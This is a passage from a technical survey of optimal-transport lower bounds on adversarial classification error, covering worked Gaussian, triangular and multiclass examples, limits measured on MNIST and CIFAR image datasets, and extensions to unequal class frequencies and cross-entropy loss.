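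At ε = 0.25 the boundary moves by 0.46, almost twice ε. Frank shows that if one density rises and the other falls around a clean boundary, the equation for the robust boundary has a solution within ε of the clean one. That argument does not apply here because both densities fall with distance from the centre.

The distance between the clean and robust classifiers' endpoints limits how much their clean errors differ. Suppose both classifiers output "1" on M intervals, and each endpoint moves by at most ε from one classifier to the other. Let K be the highest value of either density after multiplying by its class frequency. Then the robust classifier's clean error is at most 2εMK higher than the clean classifier's. Frank states a bound of 4εMK, but the proof gives 2εMK.

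To prove that the classifier is optimal, Pydi and Jog divide the line into five intervals for each class: a centre, two middle intervals and two outer ones. They match each interval of class 0 with the corresponding interval of class 1. At a budget of 0.25, the tolerance is 0.5 and the plan looks like this, with the left and right sides combined:

| Part | Distance from 0, class 0 | Distance from 0, class 1 | Share of class 0 | Share of class 1 | Matched |
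|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | below 0.50 | below 0.50 | 0.380 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| Middle | 0.50 to 1.57 | 0.50 to 2.07 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| Outer | above 1.57 | above 2.07 | 0.117 | 0.301 | 0.117 |

- **Centre.** Class 0 is denser than class 1 everywhere, so every class 1 point can be paired with a class 0 point at the same position.
- **Middle.** Both classes have the same share, and the plan pairs their points in sorted order. Each class 1 point lies farther out than its partner, but never by more than 0.5. This is because the class 0 density at any distance x in this part is at least as high as the class 1 density at x + 0.5.
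- **Outer.** The class 1 density at x + 0.5 is now the higher of the two, so every class 0 point at distance x has a partner exactly 0.5 farther out.

The plan matches a total mass of 0.816, so no classifier has an error below 0.408, the value in the earlier table. Sorted pairing over the whole line would match only 0.383. The translation attack does not help because the centres already coincide, and moving them apart can only reduce the overlap between the classes.

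Pydi and Jog extend the plan to Gaussians with different means and variances. The "0" region is then asymmetric, and each end satisfies its own boundary equation. If class 1 is N(1, 4) instead of N(0, 4), the best classifier without an attacker predicts 0 between −1.85 and 1.18 and has an error of 0.305. At a budget of 0.25, the interval grows to [−2.44, 1.48] and the error rises to 0.367. The left end moves about twice as far as the right.

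### Triangular classes

Besides the uniform classes discussed earlier, Pydi and Jog solve the problem for symmetric triangular densities, which fall in a straight line from a central peak to zero. They state the result for different centres, but the five-interval plan also works when the centres coincide. Let both classes be centred at 0, with class 0 reaching zero at a distance of 1 and class 1 at a distance of 3. The best classifier answers "0" within 0.75 + 1.25ε of the centre, and

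optimal adversarial error = ½ − (1 − ε)²/4 for ε ≤ 1.

The error is 0.25 without an attacker, 0.359 at a budget of 0.25 and 0.438 at 0.5. It reaches 1/2 at a budget of 1. Tripling every class 0 point's distance from the centre produces the class 1 distribution and moves no point by more than 2, so a budget of 1 is enough to move each class 0 point and its class 1 counterpart to their midpoint.

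## Limits measured on image datasets

Researchers have no formula for the distribution of real images, so they compute the limit from samples, using the matching method described earlier. They compare it with the errors of networks trained to resist attacks. At the values of epsilon that people usually test, the limit is zero, but the networks still make many errors.

### Two classes at a time

Bhagoji and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. From each dataset they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7, which are threes and sevens in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

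The optimal error is zero until epsilon reaches half the smallest distance between two images of different classes. After that, each additional matched pair raises it by 1/4,000.

When the budget applies to each pixel value separately (ℓ∞ distance), the limit usually rises above zero only at large budgets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it is almost always zero until the budget reaches 0.5, at which point the attacker can turn every image into the same grey. On CIFAR-10 it stays at zero up to about 0.2. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest difference between pixel values, so two images are far apart if they differ strongly in a single pixel. For example, a handwritten three and a seven nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other.

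The main comparison with networks uses Euclidean distance (ℓ2). Bhagoji and colleagues trained networks on attacked images (adversarial training), then attacked the trained networks with projected gradient descent. This attack changes an image in many small steps that each raise the network's loss. Without an attack, the networks were 99.9% accurate on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pairs and 97% accurate on cats and horses. Under attack, they made more errors than the limit requires, and the gap grew with the budget. Since a stronger attack might cause more errors, the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

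Adversarial training stopped converging above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. However, the ℓ2 budget needed to reduce every classifier to guessing is much larger on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, and Bhagoji and colleagues infer that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. Part of the difference comes from image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and an MNIST image has 784, so the same average difference per number gives about twice the distance. If overlap between the classes were what stopped the training, CIFAR-10 would have had the highest of the three training budgets rather than the lowest.

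These networks date from 2019. The limits do not depend on the networks, so they can still serve as a comparison for newer ones.

### Adding noise to the images

Pydi and Jog computed limits for classes 3 and 5 in the same three datasets and in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They sampled 5,000 images per class from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. In CIFAR-10, where the two classes are cats and dogs, the limit stays at zero up to an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, or about 0.16.

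They thought it unreasonable to expect a perfectly robust classifier against such strong attacks, and suspected that the true distributions overlap even though the samples do not. So they also computed limits for blurred data, replacing each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. People often add this kind of noise to training images to make a network more robust.

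Blurring cannot lower the limit. If we add the same random noise to both members of each pair in the best coupling of the original classes, the distance within each pair stays the same, so the blurred classes have at least as many matched pairs as the originals. The limit usually rises, because the noise spreads each image into a cloud, and clouds from different classes can overlap. For two single images 10 apart and an ℓ2 budget of 3, the limit is zero. Blurring them with Gaussian noise of σ = 5 raises it to 0.34, by the formula for two Gaussians.

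For a whole dataset, Pydi and Jog first match the original images and then couple the two clouds within each matched pair. This coupling may not be optimal, so it gives a lower bound on the optimal error. They set σ to half the mean distance between images of the two classes. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the bound is 0.25, while the limit for the unblurred images is zero.

Their lower bound of 0.25 on adversarial error for CIFAR-10 at this budget applies to a classifier that has to label noisy images. It does not support their conclusion that no algorithm can have a lower error on CIFAR-10, even if it trains on noisy images. Adding noise during training does not add noise to the images that the classifier labels afterwards. Blurring can only raise the limit, so a lower bound for the blurred classes need not hold for the original ones.

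The noise is also much larger than the attacker's perturbation. Suppose every matched pair has the mean distance D. With σ = D/2, the bound is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1 − 2ε/D. For this to equal 0.25 at ε = 3, D must be about 18, so σ is about 9. Noise with this standard deviation is added to every pixel value, which originally lies between 0 and 1. It moves a typical image by about 500 in Euclidean distance, while the attacker can move it by at most 3. With no attacker (ε = 0), the bound is still 0.16, so most of the 0.25 comes from the noise.

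*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* interprets its limit theorem for smoothed data as describing labelled images observed only after unknown noise has been added. This is a reasonable description of images from a poor camera, but the theorem still describes the noisy images, not the clean ones.

### Ten classes

A network trained on CIFAR-10 or MNIST normally has to distinguish ten classes. With more than two classes, a matching no longer gives the exact limit, because it may be possible to move three or more images from different classes to the same point. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, computed exact ℓ2 limits for three classes and bounds for all ten.

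The three-class problems used 1,000 images per class. For planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, adversarial training could not get the error much below 0.6 at a budget where the limit is close to zero. Guessing among three equally common classes gives an error of 0.67, so the network did only slightly better than guessing under attack. Larger networks helped slightly at small budgets and not at all at larger ones. The gap between the network's error and the limit was much wider than in the earlier two-class experiments.

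Dai and colleagues used the full training sets for ten classes. Their lower bound depends only on which pairs of images can be moved to the same point. At a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, they found 3 million groups of three images and 10 million groups of four that can meet at one point, but including these groups did not change the bound. An upper bound stays close to the lower one until the budget reaches about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so the limit is known fairly precisely at smaller budgets. The errors of the trained networks are far above both bounds.

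At a budget of 3, the ten-class limit on CIFAR-10 is already positive, because millions of groups of images from different classes can be moved to a common point. The limit for cats and dogs alone is still zero, so images from some other classes must be closer together.

Dai and colleagues also looked at certified networks, which have a mathematical guarantee that no attack within the budget can push the error above a stated level. The table shows the best certified errors they found in 2023.

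| Dataset, ten classes | ℓ2 budget | Limit on the training set | Best certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

A certified error can be higher than the error an attacker could cause, because the proven bound may be loose. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from loose bounds rather than from the networks.

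### The best networks as of 2026

The most common test of robustness uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ epsilon of 8/255, about 0.03. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 networks listed for this test. The most robust, a MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. The listed networks date from 2018 to 2024, so a newer one may do better.

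The limit for all ten classes at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is zero on the training set, which follows from the ℓ2 results. The limit is zero at an ℓ2 budget of 2, so no two training images of different classes are within a Euclidean distance of 4 of each other. Two images can be moved to the same point at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 only if none of their 3,072 values differ by more than 16/255. Their Euclidean distance would then be at most (16/255)√3072, or about 3.5, and no two training images of different classes are that close.

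So the best listed network has an adversarial error of about 25% at a budget where some classifier makes no errors on the training images, even under attack. That classifier also makes no errors on them without an attack, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Robustness on the training images therefore doesn't require losing accuracy on unaltered ones, but in practice robust networks do lose it. Bunzel finds that the most robust network is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary one. On average, robust networks are 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

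### Why the networks fall short of the limit

One explanation for the gap is that the classes are well separated but training fails to find the right classifier. Another is that the classes overlap but the samples are too small to show it.

The errors on training images support the first explanation. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked their networks on the same images they used to compute the limit, and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image reaches that limit. Overlap between the underlying distributions therefore cannot explain why a network does worse than the limit on those images. Dai and colleagues suggest that the networks may be unable to represent a good enough classifier, or that the optimisation may fail to find it. They propose larger networks, more data and softer training labels, though larger networks helped little in their own experiments.

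Bhagoji and colleagues think training stops converging because the attack moves many images close to the decision boundary. This may be true of the network's learned boundary, but on CIFAR-10 the nearest-image rule gives a better one. All images of different classes are more than 4 apart, so an image that moves by 1.5 is still at least 0.5 from that rule's boundary.

The gap remains when loss is measured by cross-entropy, so it is not caused by counting errors instead. Networks are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) computed the lowest possible cross-entropy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the training loss of robust networks was higher. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification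 with General Loss Functions* gives sharper limits for cross-entropy with several classes and tests them in small experiments.

A zero limit on a sample shows that a classifier could memorise that sample robustly, but not that the classes themselves are separate. It is much less clear whether a classifier could be robust on new images. The nearest-image rule, for example, is perfect on the training set but does badly on new CIFAR-10 photographs even without an attacker.

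The zero limit at 40/255 means that none of the 25 million pairs formed from 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs can be moved to the same point. This is not strong evidence of separation, because in the earlier example with points on a high-dimensional sphere, a sample of 10¹² pairs would almost certainly contain no match even though the two classes were identical. Recomputing the limit on smaller subsamples doesn't help, because every subsample also gives zero.

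General theorems do not settle the question either. For smooth attack costs, the bound for new data in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. This factor is 0.996 for 50,000 images with 3,072 dimensions, and it would still be about 0.65 if the images varied in only 25 dimensions.

The separation on MNIST is almost certainly real. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget below 0.5 cannot push a black or white pixel past the middle value, so a classifier can restore a purely black-and-white image by rounding every pixel. The attack therefore does not raise the optimal error on such images, however many there are. MNIST images are nearly black and white, with some grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, and Bhagoji and colleagues found that adversarial training works on them up to a budget of 0.4. People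 see a different digit in many of the images that Tramèr and colleagues altered by this amount, but the rounded image still identifies the original, so the problem is with using the original label, not with overlap.

For colour photographs, certified networks give an upper bound on the optimal error for new images, because the best possible classifier does at least as well as they do. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 1, the 2023 results give an upper bound of about 0.6 and the sample gives a lower bound of zero, so the optimal error could be anywhere in that range.

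In the 2024 scaling-law study described earlier, the best network failed on 2,629 of 10,000 test images attacked at 8/255, and people could no longer recognise 727 of those images. Even if real overlap between the classes caused all 727 failures, the other 1,902, or 19% of the test images, would remain. This suggests that at small budgets most of the gap comes from the networks. The evidence is not conclusive, because the attacks were aimed at the network, and attacks aimed at people might have fooled them more often.

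## Unequal class frequencies, more classes and other losses

Most of the results so far assume two equally common classes and count every error the same. In practice, one class may be rare, there may be dozens of classes, and people usually train networks to minimise cross-entropy instead of the error rate. The argument about points that can meet still applies, because a classifier has to give one prediction at each position, whichever samples the attacker moves there, but with more than two classes it involves groups of points instead of pairs.

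### When one class is more common

Let P and Q again be the distributions of class 0 and class 1, and let class 0 be T times as common as class 1, where T is at least 1. A classifier that answers "1" in a region A and "0" in the rest of the space, B, has the adversarial error

[T P(A ⊕ ε) + Q(B ⊕ ε)]/(T + 1).

There is now more of class 0 than of class 1, so an ordinary coupling cannot pair them completely. Pydi and Jog use unbalanced transport, which leaves part of the larger class unpaired. Let μ and ν be two masses spread over the space, with ν at least as large in total as μ. An unbalanced coupling pairs all of μ with part of ν, and nowhere uses more of ν than there is. By their generalised Strassen theorem, the smallest mass that such a coupling can leave in pairs more than r apart is

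supremum over closed sets A of [μ(A) − ν(A ⊕ r)].

If μ and ν both have total mass 1, this is the original theorem. For finitely many points, the result follows from linear programming duality, and Pydi and Jog extend it to other distributions by approximation.

Taking μ = Q, ν = TP and r = 2ε gives

optimal adversarial error = (1 − minimum of TV_{2ε}(R, Q))/(T + 1),

where R ranges over the distributions that give no event more than T times its probability under P. In other words, the attacker picks a part of class 0 that is as large as class 1 and as easy as possible to confuse with it. The rest of class 0 doesn't matter. The attacker can pick this part before or after moving the samples, with the same result. Like the formula for equal frequencies, this one needs the midpoint property.

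The optimal error never exceeds 1/(T + 1), because a classifier that always answers "0" misclassifies only class 1.

For a sample that contains the classes in their true proportions, the optimal error is the number of pairs in a maximum matching divided by the total number of points. Suppose class 0 has points at 0, 1, 2 and 6, class 1 has points at 1.5 and 9, and the budget is 0.5. The class 1 point at 1.5 can meet the class 0 points at 1 and 2, but a matching can pair it with only one of them. The point at 9 cannot meet any class 0 point, so the maximum matching has one pair and the optimal error is 1/6.

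Unequal frequencies can also reduce a range of optimal thresholds to one. For the intervals [0, 1] and [0.8, 1.8] with a budget of 0.1, every threshold between 0.7 and 1.1 is optimal when the classes are equally common. If class 0 is three times as common, only the threshold at 1.1 is optimal. Lowering it saves some class 1 points but loses three times as many class 0 points. The optimal error falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

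For a Gaussian example, let class 0 be N(0, 1) and class 1 be N(2, 1), with odds of 3:1 and a budget of 0.5. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A classifier with a threshold at t loses the class 0 points above t − 0.5 and the class 1 points below t + 0.5. At the best threshold, three times the class 0 density at t − 0.5 equals the class 1 density at t + 0.5. The solution is t = 1 + ln 3 ≈ 2.10, and the adversarial error is

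¾ [1 − Φ(1.60)] + ¼ Φ(0.60) ≈ 0.0412 + 0.1813 ≈ 0.223.

A coupling shows that no classifier does better. If we shift the class 1 density left by 1, the area under both it and three times the class 0 density is 0.890. We can pair each class 1 point in this shared part with a class 0 point exactly 1 to its left, which is within the tolerance. This matches 0.890 of class 1, so every classifier has an error of at least 0.890/4 ≈ 0.223.

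| Budget ε | Best threshold | Share of class 0 lost | Share of class 1 lost | Optimal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | 0.061 | 0.326 | 0.127 |
| 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.069 | 0.493 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 0.055 | 0.725 | 0.223 |
| 0.75 | 3.20 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.249 |
| 1 | none (always "0") | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Always answering "0" gives an error of 0.25, so at a budget of 0.5 the best classifier is only slightly better than ignoring the input. Under attack, it still classifies most samples from the common class correctly but misclassifies most from the rare one. A low optimal error therefore doesn't mean that a classifier can detect the rare class reliably under attack. With odds of 99:1, the optimal error is at most 0.01 even when the attacker can make the two classes identical.

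If some errors are worse than others, we can multiply each class's frequency by the loss from misclassifying it and use the ratio of the results as T. In the Gaussian example, if missing a class 1 sample is three times as bad as a false alarm, the two classes count equally again. The best threshold is then 1, and the attacker can cause an error on 31% of each class.

When class frequencies are unequal, robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered data, as Dobriban and colleagues found for Gaussian classes. The best threshold without an attacker, 1.55, has a clean error of 0.127 and an adversarial error of 0.240 at a budget of 0.5. Moving the threshold to 2.10 lowers the adversarial error to 0.223 but raises the clean error to 0.148.

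### Three points that meet only in pairs

With three classes, knowing which pairs of points lie within 2ε of each other is no longer enough to determine whether the attacker can bring all three points together. Suppose the classes are equally common and each is a single point at a corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. With a budget of ε = 0.5, the attacker can bring any two corners together at the midpoint of a side. Bringing all three together requires a budget of at least 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, the distance from each corner to the centre.

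For budgets from 0.5 up to 0.577, a deterministic classifier misclassifies at least two of the three classes. To protect a class, it must give the correct answer throughout the ball of radius ε around that class's corner. Any two of these balls overlap, so it can protect at most one class. Its error is therefore at least 2/3, which a classifier that always names the same class achieves.

A randomised classifier does better if it outputs each of the two classes with probability 1/2 where two balls overlap, and outputs the ball's own class elsewhere. It is then correct at least half the time wherever the attacker moves a sample, so its error is at most 1/2. No classifier can improve on this, because the attacker can move each class's samples to the two nearest midpoints, half to each. Two classes are then equally common at every midpoint, so any output there is wrong at least half the time.

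| Budget ε | Points that can meet | Best deterministic error | Best randomised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.577 | any two | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.577 and above | all three | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If the three classes are instead at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line, again with a budget of 0.5, every two points are within 1 of each other, as in the triangle. But the adversary can now move all three to 0.5, so even a randomised classifier has an error of 2/3. This difference does not arise when the budget limits each coordinate separately, because the balls are then boxes, and if every two of these boxes overlap, they all have a point in common.

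García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, solve the case of three points for any class frequencies. When the points can meet only in pairs, the best randomised error is 1/2 if no class makes up more than half of the samples. With frequencies of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, for example, the attacker pairs a mass of 0.25 from the first class with the same mass from the second, 0.15 from the first with the third, and 0.1 from the second with the third. If one class has a frequency of 0.6, the other two total only 0.4, so the attacker cannot pair all of its samples. The best strategy is then to always predict the common class, which gives an error of 0.4, and randomising does not help.

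### Why randomising does not help with two classes

Running a two-class randomised classifier is equivalent to picking a deterministic rule at random. The attacker's best move is the same for every rule, so knowing which one was picked would not help the attacker, and at least one rule does as well as the randomised classifier.

Suppose the classifier in the triangle example tosses a coin for each side to decide which of the two classes at its ends to name there. Whatever the result of the three tosses, at most one class is named on both of its sides, so an attacker who sees the result can cause errors on at least two classes. An attacker who doesn't see it has to choose one side for each sample and succeeds only half the time. The randomised classifier's advantage therefore depends on keeping the tosses secret, and it shrinks if the attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

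The difference also appears in the vertex covers used earlier for two samples. A classifier that misclassifies a point with probability 1/2 puts half of that point in the cover. The triangle's three links can be covered by two whole corners, or by half of each corner, which totals only 1.5. With two classes, fractional covers are no smaller than ordinary ones, because each matched pair needs a total of at least 1 and the smallest ordinary cover has only one point per pair.

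### Transport between many classes

García Trillos and colleagues replace pairs with groups. Each group contains at most one point from each class, and the attacker must be able to bring all its points to the same position. The attacker splits the data into weighted groups, so that the weights of the groups containing a point add up to the point's own weight. A point may form a group by itself. If the weights of all data points add up to 1, then

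optimal adversarial error = 1 − minimum of the total weight of the groups.

When the points of a group meet, the classifier can get only one class right, so the total weight of the groups limits how much of the data it can classify correctly. The attacker does best with large groups, because they cover the data with less total weight. In the triangle, each corner has weight 1/3, and three pairs with weight 1/6 each cover the corners with a total weight of 1/2. Once all three corners can meet, a single group of weight 1/3 is enough, and the error rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With two classes, the groups are single points and matched pairs, and the formula gives the same error as the two-class result. The formula also allows unequal class frequencies, because each class has its own total weight.

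Making the largest groups first is not always the best attack. Suppose three inner points from different classes can all meet, and each can also meet one outer point that no other point can reach. Each outer point differs in class from its inner partner, and all six points have weight 1/6. Grouping the three inner points leaves the outer ones on their own, giving four groups and an error of 1/3. Pairing each inner point with its outer partner gives three groups and an error of 1/2.

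The dual problem describes the classifier. It assigns each data point a number g between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the classifier gives the correct answer after the worst move. It maximises the weighted average of g, subject to the values in any group of points that can meet adding up to at most 1. In the triangle every g is 1/2. A classifier can be built from these values by giving each class at position x a probability equal to the largest g among the points of that class within ε of x. The points that provide these values can all meet at x, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and any remainder can go to any class.

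The same problem can be written in a form that resembles finding a Wasserstein barycentre, an average of several distributions that they can all be turned into at the lowest total transport cost. García Trillos and colleagues instead look for the smallest mass λ that is at least as large, at every position, as the mass of each class after the attack. The best classifier for the attacked data chooses the class with the most mass at each position, so the proportion it classifies correctly is the total mass of λ, and its error is 1 minus that total.

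Multimarginal transport couples several distributions at once. García Trillos and colleagues write the group problem in this form by adding an artificial "ghost" point that fills the empty places in groups with fewer points than there are classes. They prove that the two problems are equivalent for a broad family of attack costs. For a hard budget, the equivalence requires closed balls to be compact, as they are in finite-dimensional vector spaces.

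### Computing the limit for many classes

For a finite dataset, the group problem is a linear program, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly. Ten classes with 100 points each have more than 10²⁰ possible groups. García Trillos and colleagues solve smaller problems with the multimarginal Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds an entropy term that spreads weight over many groups. They apply it to samples from four classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The algorithm gives a lower bound on the optimal error, which can't exceed 0.75 for four equally common classes. They warn that standard multimarginal algorithms may require too much computation beyond four classes.

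Another method considers only small groups of points. *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (Penka, 2024) describes a 2024 algorithm that does this, by García Trillos, Jacobs, Kim and Werenski, who argue that it works well when few classes overlap in any one place. Ignoring large groups can only weaken the attacker, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the error. But if no group has more than m points, the bound can't exceed 1 − 1/m. When ten equally common classes can all meet, considering only pairs gives a bound of 0.5, although the true error is 0.9. The gap may be small at lower budgets, as Dai and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

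Penka keeps large groups but searches for useful ones instead of listing them all. A linear program with one constraint per data point has an optimal solution that uses no more groups than there are points, however many classes there are. The algorithm looks for such a solution in steps:

1. Put each point in a group of its own and solve the linear program.
2. Pick a group that the current solution uses. Add a point from a new class, or exchange one of its points for another.
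3. Keep the new group if its points fit inside a ball of radius ε.
4. After a number of such attempts, solve the program again with the enlarged list of groups, and repeat.

Each solution gives a valid lower bound on the optimal error, and the bound never falls from one step to the next. But the search may stop improving before it reaches the true optimum.

Penka tested the algorithm on 1,000 points from ten overlapping Gaussian classes in the plane. At the largest budget, 0.28, an exhaustive search found nearly 10 million groups that could meet. The genetic search, limited to 300 seconds per run, came within 1% of the exact result at every budget. Penka also tested the algorithm on 3,000 test images from 30 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs. At a Euclidean budget of 5.4, the largest groups contained images from 11 classes, and the exhaustive search took about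 45 minutes. The genetic search was within 1% of the exact result wherever Penka could compare them. At larger budgets the genetic search did not converge, so the bounds there may be too low.

Even an exact solution gives the optimum only for the sample, and as with two classes, this optimum is too low on average. The bias may be large in the CIFAR-100 test, which has only 100 images per class.

Penka also replaces the hard budget with a penalty equal to the squared distance moved divided by τ². Every group can then meet, but the attacker has to weigh the extra errors against the penalty. The dual solution speeds up the search by showing which new groups are worth adding, since a group helps only if the dual values of its points add up to more than its coefficient in the objective. On the CIFAR-100 images, the search converged in under 400 seconds for τ up to 7.

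The penalty changes the attack as well as the speed. In the triangle, the attacker moves nothing when τ is below about 0.71 and brings all three corners to the centre when τ is above that. Bringing corners together in pairs is never the only best attack. At τ = 1, the attack causes an error of 2/3 and incurs a penalty of 1/3, so the value of the penalised problem is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Values from the two kinds of attack are therefore not directly comparable.

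### Cross-entropy and other losses

If a classifier assigns probability v to the correct class, its cross-entropy loss is −ln v. This is never less than 1 − v, the probability of an error, so every lower bound on adversarial error is also a lower bound on adversarial cross-entropy. But the bound is often much too low. For example, if the attacker can make two equally common classes identical, the bound is 0.5, while the lowest possible cross-entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

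*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* gives exact limits for many losses. For each true class, the loss must be a non-negative convex function of the predicted probabilities, and at least one prediction must have a finite loss for every class. The attack must satisfy the same kind of compactness condition as before. The paper describes earlier transport results as limited to the error rate, but the 2021 cross-entropy paper from the previous section had already computed limits for that loss.

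The main theorem replaces the search over classifiers with a convex problem that has one unknown number per sample. For cross-entropy and a hard budget, each sample gets a number ψ between 0 and 1, the probability of the correct class that the classifier can guarantee under attack. The numbers in any group that can meet must add up to at most 1, because the predicted probabilities at the meeting point do. Then

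lowest adversarial cross-entropy = minimum of the average of −ln ψ.

The constraints are the same as for the error rate, but the quantity to minimise is no longer the average of 1 − ψ. In the triangle, the lowest cross-entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when the corners can meet only in pairs, and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when all three can meet.

The paper also studies a family of losses that lies between the two. For α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1, the α-logarithmic loss is

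(1 − v^(1−α))/(1 − α).

At α = 0 the loss is the probability of an error, and as α approaches 1 it becomes cross-entropy. The loss never decreases as α grows, so a lower bound computed for one α also holds for any larger α.

A sample of three points shows how the best classifier changes. The sample has a class 0 point at 0 and class 1 points at −1 and 1, and each point can move by up to 0.5. The class 0 point can meet either class 1 point, so its ψ and the ψ of each class 1 point must add up to at most 1 in each pair.

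| α | ψ for the class 0 point | ψ for each class 1 point | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error rate) | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.509 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.574 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.637 |

The classifier that minimises errors misclassifies the class 0 point. For any α above 0, the classifier that minimises the loss gives that point's correct class some probability, because the loss falls infinitely steeply as v rises from zero. The error rate gives a bound of 0.333, only about half the true limit for cross-entropy.

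The cross-entropy limit is the largest entropy of the class given the position that the attacker can produce. This is because the best classifier for the attacked data predicts the true class probabilities at each position, which makes its average loss equal to that entropy. In the example, the attacker can make the position uninformative by sending half of the class 0 weight to each side. The entropy is then that of the class frequencies, 1/3 and 2/3, which is 0.637. The paper expresses the attacker's problem as a barycentre problem in which a Kullback–Leibler term, a measure of how much two distributions differ, replaces the strict requirement that λ cover every class.

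The paper gives a formula for the best classifier under the quadratic loss, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. In the three-point example, this classifier also predicts probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and its average loss is 4/9.

The first experiment in the paper used three Gaussian classes in the plane with 20 points each. The limits rose with the budget and with α until the attacker could confuse all three classes completely. At a budget of 1, the best classifiers for cross-entropy and for the error rate differed noticeably only near the boundaries between classes. The calculation for one α was much faster when it started from the solution for a smaller α.

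The second experiment used 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and considered groups of at most two or three images. Allowing groups of three made little difference at small budgets and raised the limits at larger ones. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the limits rose in steps. The solver also did not converge for cross-entropy at large budgets under these attacks. For such cases, the paper suggests using the limit for an α slightly below 1, which is still a better bound than the error rate.

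The restriction on group size sets a ceiling on these limits. If no group has more than m images, setting every ψ to 1/m satisfies all the constraints, so the computed limit can't exceed the loss at v = 1/m:

| Largest group considered | Error rate (α = 0) | α = 0.75 | Cross-entropy (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 images | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 3 images | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| 4 images | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.39 |

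With four equally common digits, the true limits reach the values in the last row once the attacker can make every image identical. A calculation that considers only pairs then gives half the true cross-entropy limit.
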